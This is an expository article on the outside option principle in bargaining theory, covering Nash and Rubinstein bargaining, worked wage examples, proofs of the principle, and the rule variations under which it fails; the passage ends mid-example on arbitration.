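# The outside option principle and what weaker parties can claim in bargaining

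## What is an outside option, and how does it differ from what you live on while you negotiate?

The outside option principle is a result in bargaining theory, the part of economics that studies how parties divide the gains from an agreement they all want. An outside option is the alternative a negotiator can take by walking away. According to the principle, it improves the negotiator's deal only if it is worth more than the deal they would get without it, and then it raises their deal to the value of the alternative and no higher. The economists Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton worked this out in the 1980s, and in *An outside option experiment* (1989) they contrasted it with the method then usual in economic modelling, which they thought naive.

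Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, defines a bargaining situation as one in which the players have a common interest in cooperating but conflicting interests over exactly how to cooperate. Suppose a job yields 100 (in thousands of pounds over the life of the contract) if a worker and a firm agree on a wage, and nothing if they never agree. The 100 is the surplus, the amount they can divide. Both would prefer almost any division to none, but every pound the worker gains comes out of the firm's share.

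### The Nash bargaining solution

For years economists tended to think that nothing in this description settles who gets how much, and they attributed the split to "bargaining ability". The mathematician John Nash disagreed in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), where he imagined two people who are highly rational, know each other's preferences and bargain equally well. He set the value of not cooperating at zero for each of them and set out conditions that any reasonable settlement should meet. The two should not settle on a deal if another would make both better off. If they would choose a certain deal from a long list, they should still choose it when other deals are removed from the list. If their positions are exactly alike, they should get equal outcomes.

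Only one rule meets all of these conditions. The parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point, which is the pair of payoffs they get without a deal. If the worker and the firm both get nothing without a deal, splitting 100 equally gives a product of 50 × 50 = 2,500, while a 60:40 split gives only 2,400. When the parties bargain over money and value each pound equally, each gets its disagreement payoff plus half of the total gain from agreeing. If the worker gets *a* without a deal and the firm gets *b*, the worker ends up with *a* + ½(100 − *a* − *b*). For example, a worker who gets 20 without a deal, bargaining with a firm that gets nothing, ends up with 20 + 40 = 60.

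The only hard part of using the formula is choosing *a* and *b*, because talks can fail in more than one way and the payoffs depend on how they fail. Nash wrote of "no cooperation" as if it were one event.

### Three ways of not agreeing

The survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) distinguishes between an impasse that lasts forever, a decision by one side to leave, and a breakdown caused by an outside event. The worker could face any of the three.

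During the talks, the worker is on strike and draws strike pay from the union. Strike pay is an inside option, which is what a party gets in each round without agreement. The firm may have one too, if it can keep selling from a full warehouse. Muthoo (1999), in *Inside Options*, gives the example of a house seller who benefits from living in the house while she and the buyer disagree about the price.

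The worker also has a job offer from another firm. This is an outside option, which is what a party gets by ending the talks for good and doing something else. The worker cannot collect the other firm's wage and keep bargaining with the first firm. Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, calls an alternative an inside option if a party can enjoy it and still come back to the table, and an outside option if taking it ends the talks. The same kind of work can therefore be either, depending on its terms. A striker who drives a taxi in the evenings has an inside option, while a striker who signs on as a driver for good has taken an outside option.

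Finally, the talks may collapse although neither side wanted them to. For example, the customer whose order would have paid for the job cancels, so the firm closes the post and the worker lives on unemployment benefit. This differs from accepting the other job because nobody chose the collapse. The risk of collapse gives both sides a reason to settle, and to the extent that they settle for this reason, the payoffs after a collapse belong in the disagreement point.

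### Two predictions for the same worker

Suppose the other firm's offer is worth 30 to the worker. To isolate its effect on the wage, assume for now that there is no strike pay, the firm has no other candidate, and there is no risk that the talks collapse.

Models of wage talks usually treated the worker's outside offer as the disagreement payoff in Nash's formula. This gives the split-the-difference prediction, in which each party gets its outside option plus half of what is left. If there is 100 to divide, and the outside options are worth 30 to the worker and 0 to the firm, the worker gets 30 + 35 = 65 and the firm keeps 35.

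Under the outside option principle, the worker gets 50. Without the other job offer, the two would split the 100 equally. The worker would not leave a share of 50 for a job worth 30, so the firm does not need to pay more to keep the worker.

If the offer rises to 70, splitting the difference gives the worker 70 + 15 = 85, but under the principle the worker gets 70. The offer now exceeds the 50 that the worker could have had without it, so it binds and the firm must match it. The firm need not pay more, because a worker who refuses 70 from this firm can get only 70 from the other.

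| Value of the offer elsewhere | Worker's share, split-the-difference | Worker's share, outside option principle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 65 | 50 |
| 50 | 75 | 50 |
| 70 | 85 | 70 |
| 90 | 95 | 90 |

The two methods give the worker the same payoff when the offer is worthless, and nearly the same payoff when it is worth almost the whole surplus. The gap between them is widest, at 25, when the offer is exactly 50. If the parties split the difference, each extra pound on the offer gives the worker another fifty pence at any level. Under the principle, an extra pound adds nothing until the offer reaches 50, and a full pound after that. Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, state that an outside option changes the usual division only when it is binding, and that if it improves a party's payoff, that payoff must equal the value of the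 option.

The same holds for the firm. If it can hire somebody else and be left with 60, and the worker has no offer, the worker gets 40. If the worker has an offer of 70 and the firm has an alternative worth 60, they need 130 between them but have only 100, so no deal would satisfy both and each should go elsewhere.

Strike pay works differently. Suppose the union pays the worker 20 for every 100 that the job would have yielded over the same stretch of time, while the firm earns nothing during the strike. According to Binmore and colleagues, these payments during the dispute are the ones that belong in Nash's formula. The worker's share is then 20 + 40 = 60. So strike pay of 20 raises the share by 10, while a job offer of 30, which is the larger sum, leaves it where it was. What a party lives on during the talks enters at every value, however small, and what it could get by leaving enters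 only above a threshold. (A worker with both the strike pay and the offer of 30 gets 60. With an offer of 70 the worker gets 70.)

### Patience and empty threats

Splitting the difference and the outside option principle both assume that the parties are rational and well informed. To choose between them, economists have to work out, move by move, what would happen after a refusal, which requires two more ideas.

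If delay cost nothing, neither side would have a reason to give way. Economists measure the cost of delay with a discount factor, δ (delta), which is the fraction of its value that a payoff keeps when it comes one round later. With δ = 0.9, a wage of 100 agreed in the next round is worth 90 now. A patient party has a δ near 1, and someone who needs the money this week has a much lower one. The more patient party gets more, as in Muthoo's example of a union that can hold out longer because it has a large strike fund.

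The other idea is a standard for threats. *ECO2030* (Osborne, 2018), a set of lecture slides on microeconomic theory, illustrates it with a two-round negotiation. If the worker and the firm negotiate this way, with δ = 0.9 for both, the firm first proposes a division. The worker may accept, or refuse and make a proposal in the next round. If the firm refuses that one, both get nothing. In the last round the firm chooses between the worker's proposal and zero, so it will accept almost any share, however small, and the worker can claim the whole 100. That is worth 90 to the worker in the first round, so the firm must offer 90 at the start and keeps 10.

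If the worker believed it, the firm could do better by announcing that it will turn down anything below 50. But by refusing an offer in the last round, the firm would lose the amount offered and gain nothing, so a worker who thinks ahead ignores the announcement. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody, at any point in the game, relies on a threat that they would not carry out.

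The result is lopsided because the fixed last round lets one side make the final offer. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein solved the version without a last round, in which the parties take turns proposing for as long as they like. If both are equally patient and their δ is near 1, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is an immediate deal close to 50:50. Nash's solution is also 50:50 when both sides would get nothing if they never agreed. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) showed that this match is general. As the pressure to settle becomes very slight, the outcome of alternating offers approaches Nash's solution, provided the proper disagreement point is used.

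With these tools, the job offer of 30 looks much like the firm's announcement. A worker who can get 50 by staying would lose 20 by leaving, so "pay me 65 or I go" is a threat the worker would not carry out. The full proof has to show that this holds in every round. In *Non-Cooperative Bargaining Theory*, an early introduction to this way of modelling, Sutton (1986) used the effect of an outside option as the main example of what the method could add to Nash's approach.

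Wickelgren argues that legal scholars have often chosen the wrong method, and that the choice matters in practice. He takes a simplified version of an Oklahoma lawsuit, *Peevyhouse v. Garland Coal*, from an article by Ian Ayres and Kristin Madison. A mining company has promised to put back the topsoil on a farm. The work would cost the company $30,000 and is worth $8,000 to the farmer. If a court orders the company to do it, the two have $22,000 to gain from a payment that releases the company instead. Ayres and Madison split that gain equally, so the farmer gets 8,000 + 11,000 = $19,000. Wickelgren puts the payment at $8,000. Once the soil is back there is nothing left to bargain over, so the order is an outside option, and the company loses nothing by delaying. On his figure, a farmer who could have had $10,000 in damages gains nothing by demanding restoration as a bluff, so courts need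 to worry less about such demands. By contrast, he concludes that a coal seller whose customer must keep buying every month does have leverage, because the seller earns profits while negotiating, which makes the contract an inside option.

### What a party can get and what it is owed

All of these figures are predictions of what a party can get from a self-interested opponent, not judgments about what it deserves. The field's vocabulary can mislead. Nash called the deals that his two people would accept "fair bargains", but he explained his condition of equal treatment as equality of bargaining skill, which is no ground for a moral claim. Binmore and his colleagues wrote in their 1989 survey that the theory has "only peripheral relevance" to what a just agreement would be.

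Two workers who do the same job equally well, one with an outside offer of 30 and the other with an outside offer of 70, get 50 and 70 under the principle. Hardly anyone would argue that the second has earned the extra 20. Wickelgren points out that the principle often yields more equal divisions than splitting the difference does, and someone who cares about equality may prefer it for that reason. But the argument for it as a prediction is based on which threats a person would carry out.

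The two questions differ most for people with little to live on. Muthoo observes that someone who has been out of work for a long time may accept almost any wage, and that employers can use this to keep most of the gains. His account explains the low wage without defending it. He also suggests that a legal minimum wage would strengthen the bargaining power of the long-term unemployed, but bargaining theory does not settle whether they ought to have that help.

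## Why does an outside option that nobody would use leave the deal unchanged?

It is easy to believe that a worker would not leave a share of 50 for a job worth 30 in a single round of talks. But the talks have no fixed end, so a proof has to cover every round, even one that follows ten refusals. The proof starts from a game in which neither side can leave.

### The game without a way out

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982), two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1, with no limit on the number of rounds. Here, the players are a firm and a worker with the same discount factor δ, the firm proposes first, and the surplus is 1 instead of 100. A share of *x* agreed in the third round is worth δ²*x* in the first. If the two never agree, both get nothing.

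Every round of this game looks the same except for whose turn it is. Earlier refusals do not change the size of the pie or the number of rounds ahead. So we can reasonably guess that there is an equilibrium in which whoever proposes always keeps the same share, *p*.

A responder who refuses becomes the proposer one round later and gets *p* then, which is worth δ*p* now. The responder should therefore accept any offer above δ*p* and refuse any offer below it. A proposer who offers more than δ*p* gives money away for nothing, and one who offers less has to wait a round and then take the responder's share. The best proposal is to offer exactly δ*p* and keep the rest:

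*p* = 1 − δ*p*, so *p* = 1/(1 + δ).

The responder gets what remains, δ/(1 + δ).

With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the firm keeps 1/1.9 = 0.526 and offers the worker 0.474. The worker could refuse and claim 0.526 in the next round, but the delay would reduce its value to 0.9 × 0.526 = 0.474, the same as the firm's offer. If the worker refused, the firm would get 0.474 a round late, worth 0.426 today, so it prefers to keep 0.526 now. The two agree immediately, and the firm gets slightly more only because it makes the first offer.

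Each player is indifferent between accepting and rejecting the other's proposal, and Osborne calls this balance the defining property of the equilibrium. The indifferent worker still accepts 0.474 because otherwise the firm would have no best proposal. If the worker refused 0.474 and accepted anything above it, the firm could improve on any accepted offer by offering slightly less, so the two plans could not form an equilibrium.

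### Why there is no other equilibrium

The assumption that everyone does the same thing in every round is a strong one. Under it, a worker would still expect a 50:50 offer next time even if a firm that ought to offer 50:50 had demanded 60:40 in every round so far. In their 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues therefore don't assume this for the game, and use a proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton that doesn't require it.

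Let *M* be the most that a proposer could get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, and *m* the least. A responder who refuses can get at most *M* one round later, and so will accept anything above δ*M* now. The proposer is therefore guaranteed 1 − δ*M*, so *m* is at least 1 − δ*M*. A responder who refuses will also get at least *m* in the next round, and so will not accept less than δ*m* now, which means *M* is at most 1 − δ*m*. Together these bounds give *M* ≤ 1 − δ(1 − δ*M*), which simplifies to *M* ≤ 1/(1 + δ), so *m* is at least 1/(1 + δ). Since *m* cannot exceed *M*, both equal 1/(1 + δ), and there is only one possible outcome.

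The same narrowing occurs if the game has a fixed last round and that round moves further away. Ingolf Ståhl had studied alternating offers in this form before Rubinstein, working backwards from the last round. In the two-round negotiation described earlier, the firm kept 0.1 because the worker made the last proposal. With three rounds the firm makes the last proposal and gets 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.91. With four it gets 0.181, and with five 0.837. The swings shrink with more rounds. A first proposer gets 0.524 in a game of fifty rounds and 0.529 in a game of fifty-one, so by then it hardly matters who makes the last proposal. According to the 1989 survey, Binmore's 1985 work showed that whenever the endless game has a single equilibrium outcome, the outcomes of the finite games approach it.

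The theorem needs a pie that the parties can divide finely. Binmore and colleagues point out that if two people must split a dollar in whole cents and δ is above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. Waiting a round then costs each of them less than a cent, so neither can use a slightly better offer to get the other to agree sooner. They think people usually distinguish amounts of money more finely than degrees of impatience, in which case the result stands.

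### Adding the way out

Osborne introduces outside options with a game in which the firm makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the worker can accept, refuse, or quit for another job worth *b*. Without the other job, the worker gets nothing, because they would accept any positive amount rather than refuse. If the other job is worth 0.3, the firm has to offer 0.3 and has no reason to offer more. Even a poor job therefore raises what the worker gets in this game.

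In the endless game the worker would have ended up with more than zero. Suppose that a worker who has just refused the firm's offer can quit and take *b*. The firm has no alternative of its own, so it would then get nothing. Refusing is now worth the larger of *b* and the value today of making a counter-offer in the next round, so the firm has to offer that much. The claim is that this amount equals the larger of *b* and δ/(1 + δ).

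Suppose the option is worth no more than δ/(1 + δ), and let *F* be the most that the firm could get as proposer in any equilibrium. When the worker proposes, the firm can get at most *F* by waiting a round, so it accepts any offer above δ*F*. The worker can therefore get 1 − δ*F*, or arbitrarily close to it. In the round before, refusing the firm's offer in order to make this counter-offer is worth at least δ(1 − δ*F*) to the worker. The firm can keep at most the rest, so *F* ≤ 1 − δ(1 − δ*F*), which again gives *F* ≤ 1/(1 + δ). With this bound on *F*, δ(1 − δ*F*) is at least δ/(1 + δ), so a counter-offer is always worth at least as much to the worker as the option.

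So in every round, and after any history of refusals, the worker can do at least as well without quitting, because *F* was the most the firm could get in any equilibrium. Removing the outside option changes nothing that either side would do, so the worker gets δ/(1 + δ), as in the game without that option.

Now suppose the worker's outside option *b* is worth more than δ/(1 + δ). The firm cannot keep more than 1 − *b*, since the worker can always leave with *b*. It would have to pay more than *b* only if making a counter-offer could be worth more than *b* to the worker. Let *W* be the most the worker could get as proposer, and suppose that δ*W* is larger than *b*. When the firm proposes, it can secure a deal by offering just over δ*W*, so it is sure of 1 − δ*W*. When it responds, it will refuse anything below δ(1 − δ*W*). Hence *W* ≤ 1 − δ(1 − δ*W*), which gives *W* ≤ 1/(1 + δ). So δ*W* is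 at most δ/(1 + δ), which is less than *b*, and this contradicts the supposition. A counter-offer is therefore never worth more to the worker than leaving, so the worker accepts *b* and the firm offers exactly that.

With δ = 0.9, an outside option of 0.3 leaves the worker's share at 0.474. A worker who refuses an offer of 0.474 would get only 0.3 by walking out, while making a counter-offer is worth 0.474.

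An outside option of 0.6 raises the worker's share to exactly 0.6. If the worker turned down 0.6 and made a counter-offer, the firm could refuse it, propose again in the following round and keep 0.4, which is worth 0.36 to the firm at the time of the counter-offer. The firm would therefore accept 0.36, leaving the worker 0.64. But the worker would get that 0.64 a round later, so it is worth only 0.576 when the firm offers 0.6. A worker who refuses the offer does best by taking the outside option, which is also worth 0.6, so refusing gains nothing.

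The table gives the worker's share when the firm proposes first.

| Discount factor δ | No option | Option of 0.3 | Option of 0.4 | Option of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 0.9 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.600 |
| 0.99 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.600 |
| Limit as δ approaches 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.600 |

As δ approaches 1, the worker's share tends to the larger of *b* and one half, whoever proposes first. A worker who proposes first with an option of 0.6 gets 0.64 when δ is 0.9 and 0.604 when δ is 0.99. An option of 0.4 binds when δ is 0.5 but not when δ is 0.9, because a responder who loses less by waiting gets more without any option.

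The one-half share also depends on the two sides being equally patient. Osborne's general formula gives a responder δ₂(1 − δ₁)/(1 − δ₁δ₂), where δ₁ is the proposer's discount factor and δ₂ the responder's. If the firm proposes and its factor is 0.9 while the worker's is 0.8, the worker gets 0.286 without an option. The job offer of 0.3 that was useless before is now better, so the firm has to raise its offer to 0.3. Rubinstein also solved a version in which each refusal costs each side a fixed sum instead of a fraction of the pie. When the proposer has the lower cost, the proposer takes everything. A worker responding to such a proposer would get nothing, so an option worth anything would bind. An option has to beat the share its holder would otherwise get, which need not be half the surplus.

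The result extends to bargains in which both sides can leave. The version in the 1989 survey requires the two options together to be worth less than 2δ/(1 + δ), which is 0.947 when δ is 0.9, so they cannot both bind. If only one binds and its holder is responding to an offer, the holder gets the option's value and the other side keeps the rest.

### Why the firm can ignore 0.3 and need only match 0.6

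The firm can ignore a threat to leave for 0.3 because the worker gets 0.474 by staying. It believes a threat to leave for 0.6, but it only has to offer 0.6 to keep the worker. Splitting the difference would add half of the remaining 0.4 and bring the worker to 0.8. The firm has no reason to go beyond 0.6, though, because the worker has no good way to withhold that 0.4. The worker would get 0.6 by leaving and 0.576 by staying to argue.

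This argument depends on which threats count. Binmore and colleagues consider a player who could bind himself to hold out for some share *a*. The other player could then do no better than hold out for 1 − *a*, and the two would settle there. This would work for any *a*, so requiring only that each side's plan be the best reply to the other's would rule out almost nothing. Like the economist Thomas Schelling, Binmore and colleagues doubt that people can often bind themselves in this way. A bargainer may call an offer final, but the other side can dismiss that as "mere bombast" unless the bargainer would gain by sticking to it.

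That doubt is reasonable for an ordinary wage negotiation, where a worker can back down the next day and lose little more than some pride. It is weaker where someone can commit to a position. If a union leader would lose office by signing for less than 65, the firm should take the threat to refuse seriously, and the outside option has little to do with it.

### How economists arrived at the result

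The result developed over about five years, in papers on different problems. Shaked and Sutton (1984), in *Involuntary Unemployment as a Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, set out to explain why unemployed people willing to work for less don't drive wages down until they find jobs, as the textbook view predicts. In their model, a firm can switch between rival workers, subject to certain frictions, which puts the workers it already deals with ("insiders") in a different position from the rest ("outsiders"). A firm that replaces an insider with an outsider has to start bargaining again, and the newcomer is then an insider too. If switching takes time, the threat to switch is weaker than it seems, and the insider's wage can stay above what outsiders would accept. The firm's outside option is therefore worth little, even though the firm looks like the stronger party.

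Binmore's 1985 paper and the three that followed it simplified the problem. Abreu and Manea note that all four gave the outside option a fixed value, as in the proof above, whereas in Shaked and Sutton's model its value depends on how bargaining with the next worker would go. Binmore's concern was partly technical, and his method also covered players whose attitude to delay changes from one round to the next, which Rubinstein's assumptions had excluded.

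In their 1986 article on the Nash solution, Binmore and colleagues criticized economists who used Nash's formula without asking why the parties wanted to settle. They built one model in which the parties want to avoid delay and another in which chance may end the talks after any refusal. The second model justifies splitting the difference. If the worker falls back on 0.3 when the talks collapse, the firm falls back on nothing, and the chance of collapse in each round is tiny, the worker's share is close to 0.3 plus half of the remaining 0.7, or 0.65. The 0.3 raises the worker's share by 0.15 here, though it added nothing as an outside option. A worker who refuses an offer in this model risks ending up with 0.3 whether or not they want it, so the 0.3 affects the value of every refusal.

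Sutton explained the result informally in the same year, and in 1989 Binmore and colleagues tested it against split-the-difference with people bargaining in a laboratory.

Watson's *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options* credits the 1989 paper with originating the principle. Sutton had published his analysis three years earlier, which suggests a more gradual origin, but the 1989 paper did use the result to compare two competing predictions. A year later, Osborne and Rubinstein's *Bargaining and markets* (1990) gave the theory a textbook treatment with detailed proofs.

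Abreu and Manea have since returned to options whose value is determined by the bargaining itself. In their model, a seller has one item and can deal with either of two buyers, one of whom values it at 100 and the other at less. The seller's outside option when bargaining with the first buyer is to sell to the second. If the second buyer values the item at 30, patient players trade at about 50 and the second buyer has no effect on the price. If the second buyer values it at 70, the price is close to 70, and the first buyer still almost always gets the item. The probability that the seller approaches the second buyer shrinks towards zero as the players become more patient, but it is still enough to keep the price near 70. Abreu and Manea derive this by assuming that nobody's behaviour depends on what happened in earlier rounds. Without that assumption, their model also has equilibria that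 violate the principle.

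## Under what rules of bargaining does the principle fail?

The proof assumed that the worker could quit only just after turning down an offer from the firm, and that the firm got nothing if the worker left. The result can fail if the worker can quit at a different moment, or if quitting leaves the firm nearly as well off as a deal would, because the game can then have several equilibria. In some of them the option brings the worker more than it is worth, and in others the worker would do better without it.

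### Quitting after the other side refuses

Osborne and Rubinstein compare two versions of the alternating-offers game that differ only in when the worker may leave. The first is the game used in the proof, which has a single outcome. In the second, the worker can leave only after the firm refuses the worker's offer.

Small outside options still have no effect under this rule. With δ = 0.9 and the firm proposing first, the worker gets 0.474, as before, if the option is worth less than δ²/(1 + δ) = 0.426. The cut-off is below 0.474 because a worker who stays after the firm refuses an offer has to wait a round for the firm to offer 0.474, which is worth 0.9 × 0.474 = 0.426 at the time of the refusal.

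If the option *b* lies between 0.426 and δ² = 0.81, any share for the worker from *b*/δ to δ can be an equilibrium. A worker with an option of 0.6 would get exactly 0.6 under the usual rule, but can now get anything from 0.667 to 0.9.

The order of moves explains the difference. A worker who can quit only when answering an offer must hear the offer first, so the firm can always match the outside option and need not pay more. A worker who can quit after the firm refuses a proposal can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand. If the firm believes the demand is final, it expects to get nothing by refusing, so it should accept any division, even one that gives the worker the whole surplus. The firm makes the first proposal, so it avoids this demand by offering the worker 0.9, the value today of getting the whole surplus a round later, and keeps 0.1.

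The firm should believe the threat only if the worker would carry it out. Suppose the firm has refused and the worker fails to leave. Both sides might then expect the firm to treat the threat as empty and to offer 0.667 in the next round, which is worth 0.9 × 0.667 = 0.6 today, the same as the outside option. A worker who expects this is indifferent between leaving and staying. The threat to leave is therefore consistent with subgame perfection, but there is also another equilibrium in which the firm expects the worker to stay and pays only 0.667. If the firm offered less than that, expectations would change, and the worker would refuse and make a final demand that the firm would now believe.

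Cunyat (1998), in *Strategic Negotiations and Outside Options*, considers the principle valid in this game because options below the cut-off have no effect. But an option of 0.6 that brings 0.9 violates the other half of the principle, which says that a binding option brings the worker no more than its own value. For options above 0.81, Cunyat finds that the equilibrium is again unique. The firm pays 0.9 because the worker would certainly leave after a refusal.

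Which rule is realistic depends on how people deal with each other. According to Binmore and colleagues, the rule that a party must hear an offer before leaving describes traditional face-to-face bargaining. Shaked, who found the multiple equilibria, was thinking of markets in which people make binding deals quickly over the telephone. A caller can name a price, hang up if it is refused and make a deal with somebody else. Binmore and colleagues warn that such apparently minor changes in the rules can matter a great deal.

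In many wage negotiations, the worker can leave after either side refuses a proposal. *On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation* models this case with a worker who brings a better outside offer back to the current employer. If the two are patient enough, any wage between the outside offer and the entire net surplus can be an equilibrium. In some equilibria the worker leaves, which never happens under the usual rule.

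Timing also matters when the value of the option changes. Cunyat describes a 1994 model by Rubio in which the worker can leave only when answering an offer, but the option is worth different amounts in different rounds. Suppose it is worth 0.8 two rounds from now and nothing at any other time, with δ = 0.9. In that round, the firm has to offer 0.8 and keeps 0.2. In the round before, the worker proposes, offers the firm 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and keeps 0.82. The firm therefore has to offer 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.738 at the start, even though the worker would get nothing by leaving then. The principle still holds in this model, but the option binds if it is worth more than 0.474 in any round in which the worker answers an offer.

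In *Randomly available outside options in bargaining*, outside options become available at random. Options of intermediate value allow a continuum of outcomes, some with delay. When the options are valuable, the parties may delay a deal without threatening each other, because they are waiting for an option to arrive.

### When both sides can quit

In *Rubinstein bargaining with two-sided outside options*, Ponsatí and Sákovics (1998) let either side leave after any refusal. This produces a continuum of equilibrium outcomes, even if both sides would get nothing by leaving. *Essays on Bargaining with Outside Options*, by Adamuz Peña, gives the exact ranges. Suppose the firm's option is worth *b*₁, the worker's is worth *b*₂, both have the same discount factor δ, and the firm proposes first. If *b*₁ is at most δ(1 − *b*₂) and *b*₂ is at most δ(1 − *b*₁), the firm can get anything from 1 − δ(1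 − *b*₁) to 1 − *b*₂.

With δ = 0.9 and both options worth nothing, the firm's share can be anything from 0.1 to 1, compared with 0.526 in the game where nobody can leave. The right to leave can therefore win the firm the entire surplus, even though leaving is worth nothing.

Suppose the firm demands the whole surplus and says that it will leave if the worker refuses. If the worker refuses and the firm stays, the worker makes the next offer and can also demand everything. The firm would then get nothing, which is also what it gets by leaving now, so it may as well leave. The worker expects this and gains nothing by refusing. At the other end of the range, the worker expects the firm to stay after a refusal, and both expect the worker's next demand for everything to succeed. The whole surplus in the next round is worth 0.9 to the worker today, so the firm has to offer that much.

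With options worth nothing, all this depends on a tie, but it no longer does if the options have any value at all. Suppose each side can leave for 0.2. A firm that leaves now gets 0.2. If it stays and faces a final demand in the next round, it gets 0.2 a round later, which is worth 0.18 now. Leaving is then strictly better, and the firm's equilibrium share can be anything from 0.28 to 0.8, even though the principle would ignore both options.

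Cunyat contrasts this with the game in which only the worker can make final demands. There, the worker does reasonably well even when responding to offers, so leaving for a small outside option would be foolish. When both sides can make final demands, either may do very badly in the next round, so leaving may be better than staying, however small the outside option.

There is only one equilibrium if the two options add up to nearly all of the surplus. If the firm can leave for 0.5 and the worker for 0.45, the firm's threat to leave is always credible, because even its best result in the next round, 0.55, is worth only 0.495 today. The worker gets 0.45 and the firm gets the remaining 0.55.

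Some of the other equilibria waste much of the surplus. Both sides make offers they know the other will refuse, and neither deviates because it would face its own worst equilibrium from then on. By Adamuz Peña's formula, when δ = 0.9 and the outside options are worth nothing, the parties can delay agreement for up to fifteen rounds, by which time the surplus has lost about four-fifths of its value.

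The principle still holds when both sides can leave, as long as each can do so only when answering an offer. It can fail when a party can leave after the other side has refused its proposal.

### When quitting also pays the other side

Watson studies an option that only one side can take but that gives both a payoff. For example, a manufacturer and an inventor already have a contract that fixes what the manufacturer pays on launching a new product. While they discuss better terms, the manufacturer can end the talks at any time by launching on the old terms.

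In each round of Watson's model, the option-holder proposes with probability π₁ and the other party with probability π₂. After any refusal, the holder can leave, which gives the holder *w*₁ and the other party *w*₂. Watson considers only stationary equilibria, in which neither party's behaviour depends on earlier rounds. Without the option, the holder would get π₁ of a surplus of 1 and the other party would get π₂.

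His theorem uses two comparisons. The first is whether *w*₁ is greater than δπ₁, the value today of what the holder would get in the next round if there were no option. The second is whether *w*₁ + φ*w*₂ is at least φ, where φ = δπ₁/(1 − δπ₂). As δ approaches 1, φ does too, so the second comparison becomes a test of whether leaving wastes anything. The table shows the results, where *s* is the waste, 1 − *w*₁ − *w*₂. The examples use δ = 0.9 and equal weights, so δπ₁ = 0.45 and φ = 0.818.

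| Region | Conditions | Equilibrium payoffs (holder, other) | Example of option payoffs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | *w*₁ ≤ δπ₁ and *w*₁ + φ*w*₂ < φ | (π₁, π₂) | (0.30, 0.20) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| B | *w*₁ > δπ₁ and *w*₁ + φ*w*₂ < φ | (*w*₁/δ, 1 − *w*₁/δ) | (0.60, 0.20) | (0.667, 0.333) |
| C | *w*₁ ≤ δπ₁ and *w*₁ + φ*w*₂ ≥ φ | all three of the others | (0.30, 0.65) | (0.325, 0.675), (0.333, 0.667) or (0.5, 0.5) |
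| D | *w*₁ > δπ₁ and *w*₁ + φ*w*₂ ≥ φ | (*w*₁ + π₁*s*, *w*₂ + π₂*s*) | (0.60, 0.35) | (0.625, 0.375) |

Regions A and B fit the principle when δ is close to 1. Region D follows the split-the-difference formula, but so little is wasted that the formula gives the holder about 0.60.

Region C contradicts the principle. When each side gets 0.5, staying is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the manufacturer. Its option of 0.30 is lower, so under the principle it should have no effect. There is an equilibrium in which each side gets 0.5 and the manufacturer never leaves.

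But suppose both sides expect the manufacturer to launch after any refusal. The inventor needs to offer only 0.30 when proposing and keeps 0.70. When the manufacturer proposes, the inventor will refuse anything under 0.65, so the manufacturer keeps 0.35. On average the manufacturer gets 0.325 and the inventor 0.675. After a refusal, another round is worth 0.9 × 0.325 = 0.2925 to the manufacturer, which is less than the 0.30 from launching. So the manufacturer would launch after a refusal, as both expected, and it ends up far worse off than a manufacturer with no option to launch.

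In the equilibrium between these two, the manufacturer launches with probability two-thirds after a refusal. It is willing to randomize because staying is worth exactly 0.30, the same as launching.

The low equilibrium exists only if walking out wastes almost nothing. Each side's expected payoff from another round includes half of what leaving would waste, so if the waste were larger, the manufacturer would stay. The manufacturer leaves only if (1 − δ)*w*₁ is more than δπ₁*s*, where *s* is the waste. In the example, 0.1 × 0.30 must exceed 0.45 × *s*, so the waste must be under 0.067, and it is 0.05. If the inventor got only 0.50 from a launch on the old terms, the waste would be 0.20. Another round would then be worth 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36 to the manufacturer, more than the 0.30 from leaving, so it would stay.

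This condition is much stricter when the parties are patient. With δ = 0.99, the waste would have to be under about 0.006. Watson's result therefore matters for contracts, where one side can often carry out the old terms at almost no loss. It doesn't undermine the principle where walking out destroys a good part of the surplus, as when a worker and a firm with no alternative part ways.

Watson gives an example in which the principle's failure is useful. An inventor can spend money to raise a product's value to a manufacturer from 2 to 10, but no court can verify the spending. If the two bargain only afterwards, with equal weights, the inventor gets 5 after spending and 1 otherwise, and so will not spend more than 4, even though the spending adds 8. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

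Suppose they sign a contract beforehand that lets the manufacturer launch at any time for a payment of 9. If the inventor has spent the money, a launch gives the manufacturer 1 and the inventor 9, and wastes nothing. Under the principle, the manufacturer would ignore this option, delay production and bargain the payment down to 5, but Watson shows that there is also an equilibrium in which the inventor gets 9. If the inventor has not spent the money, launching would cost the manufacturer 7, so the option is useless and each side gets 1. The inventor therefore gets 8 more by spending the money, and does so whenever it is worthwhile. This depends on both expecting the equilibrium with 9, because the one with 5 still exists.

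A way out that needs both sides' consent can also hurt one of them. In *Going alone together*, Manzini and Mariotti cite divorce, inheritance and arbitration as cases in which the parties can leave the talks only together. Adamuz Peña describes their 2001 model, in which a party that refuses an offer can make a counter-offer in the next round or propose arbitration at once, and the other side can refuse arbitration. Suppose an arbitrator would award 0.7 to a firm and 0.3 to a worker, and the procedure costs each of them 0.01.

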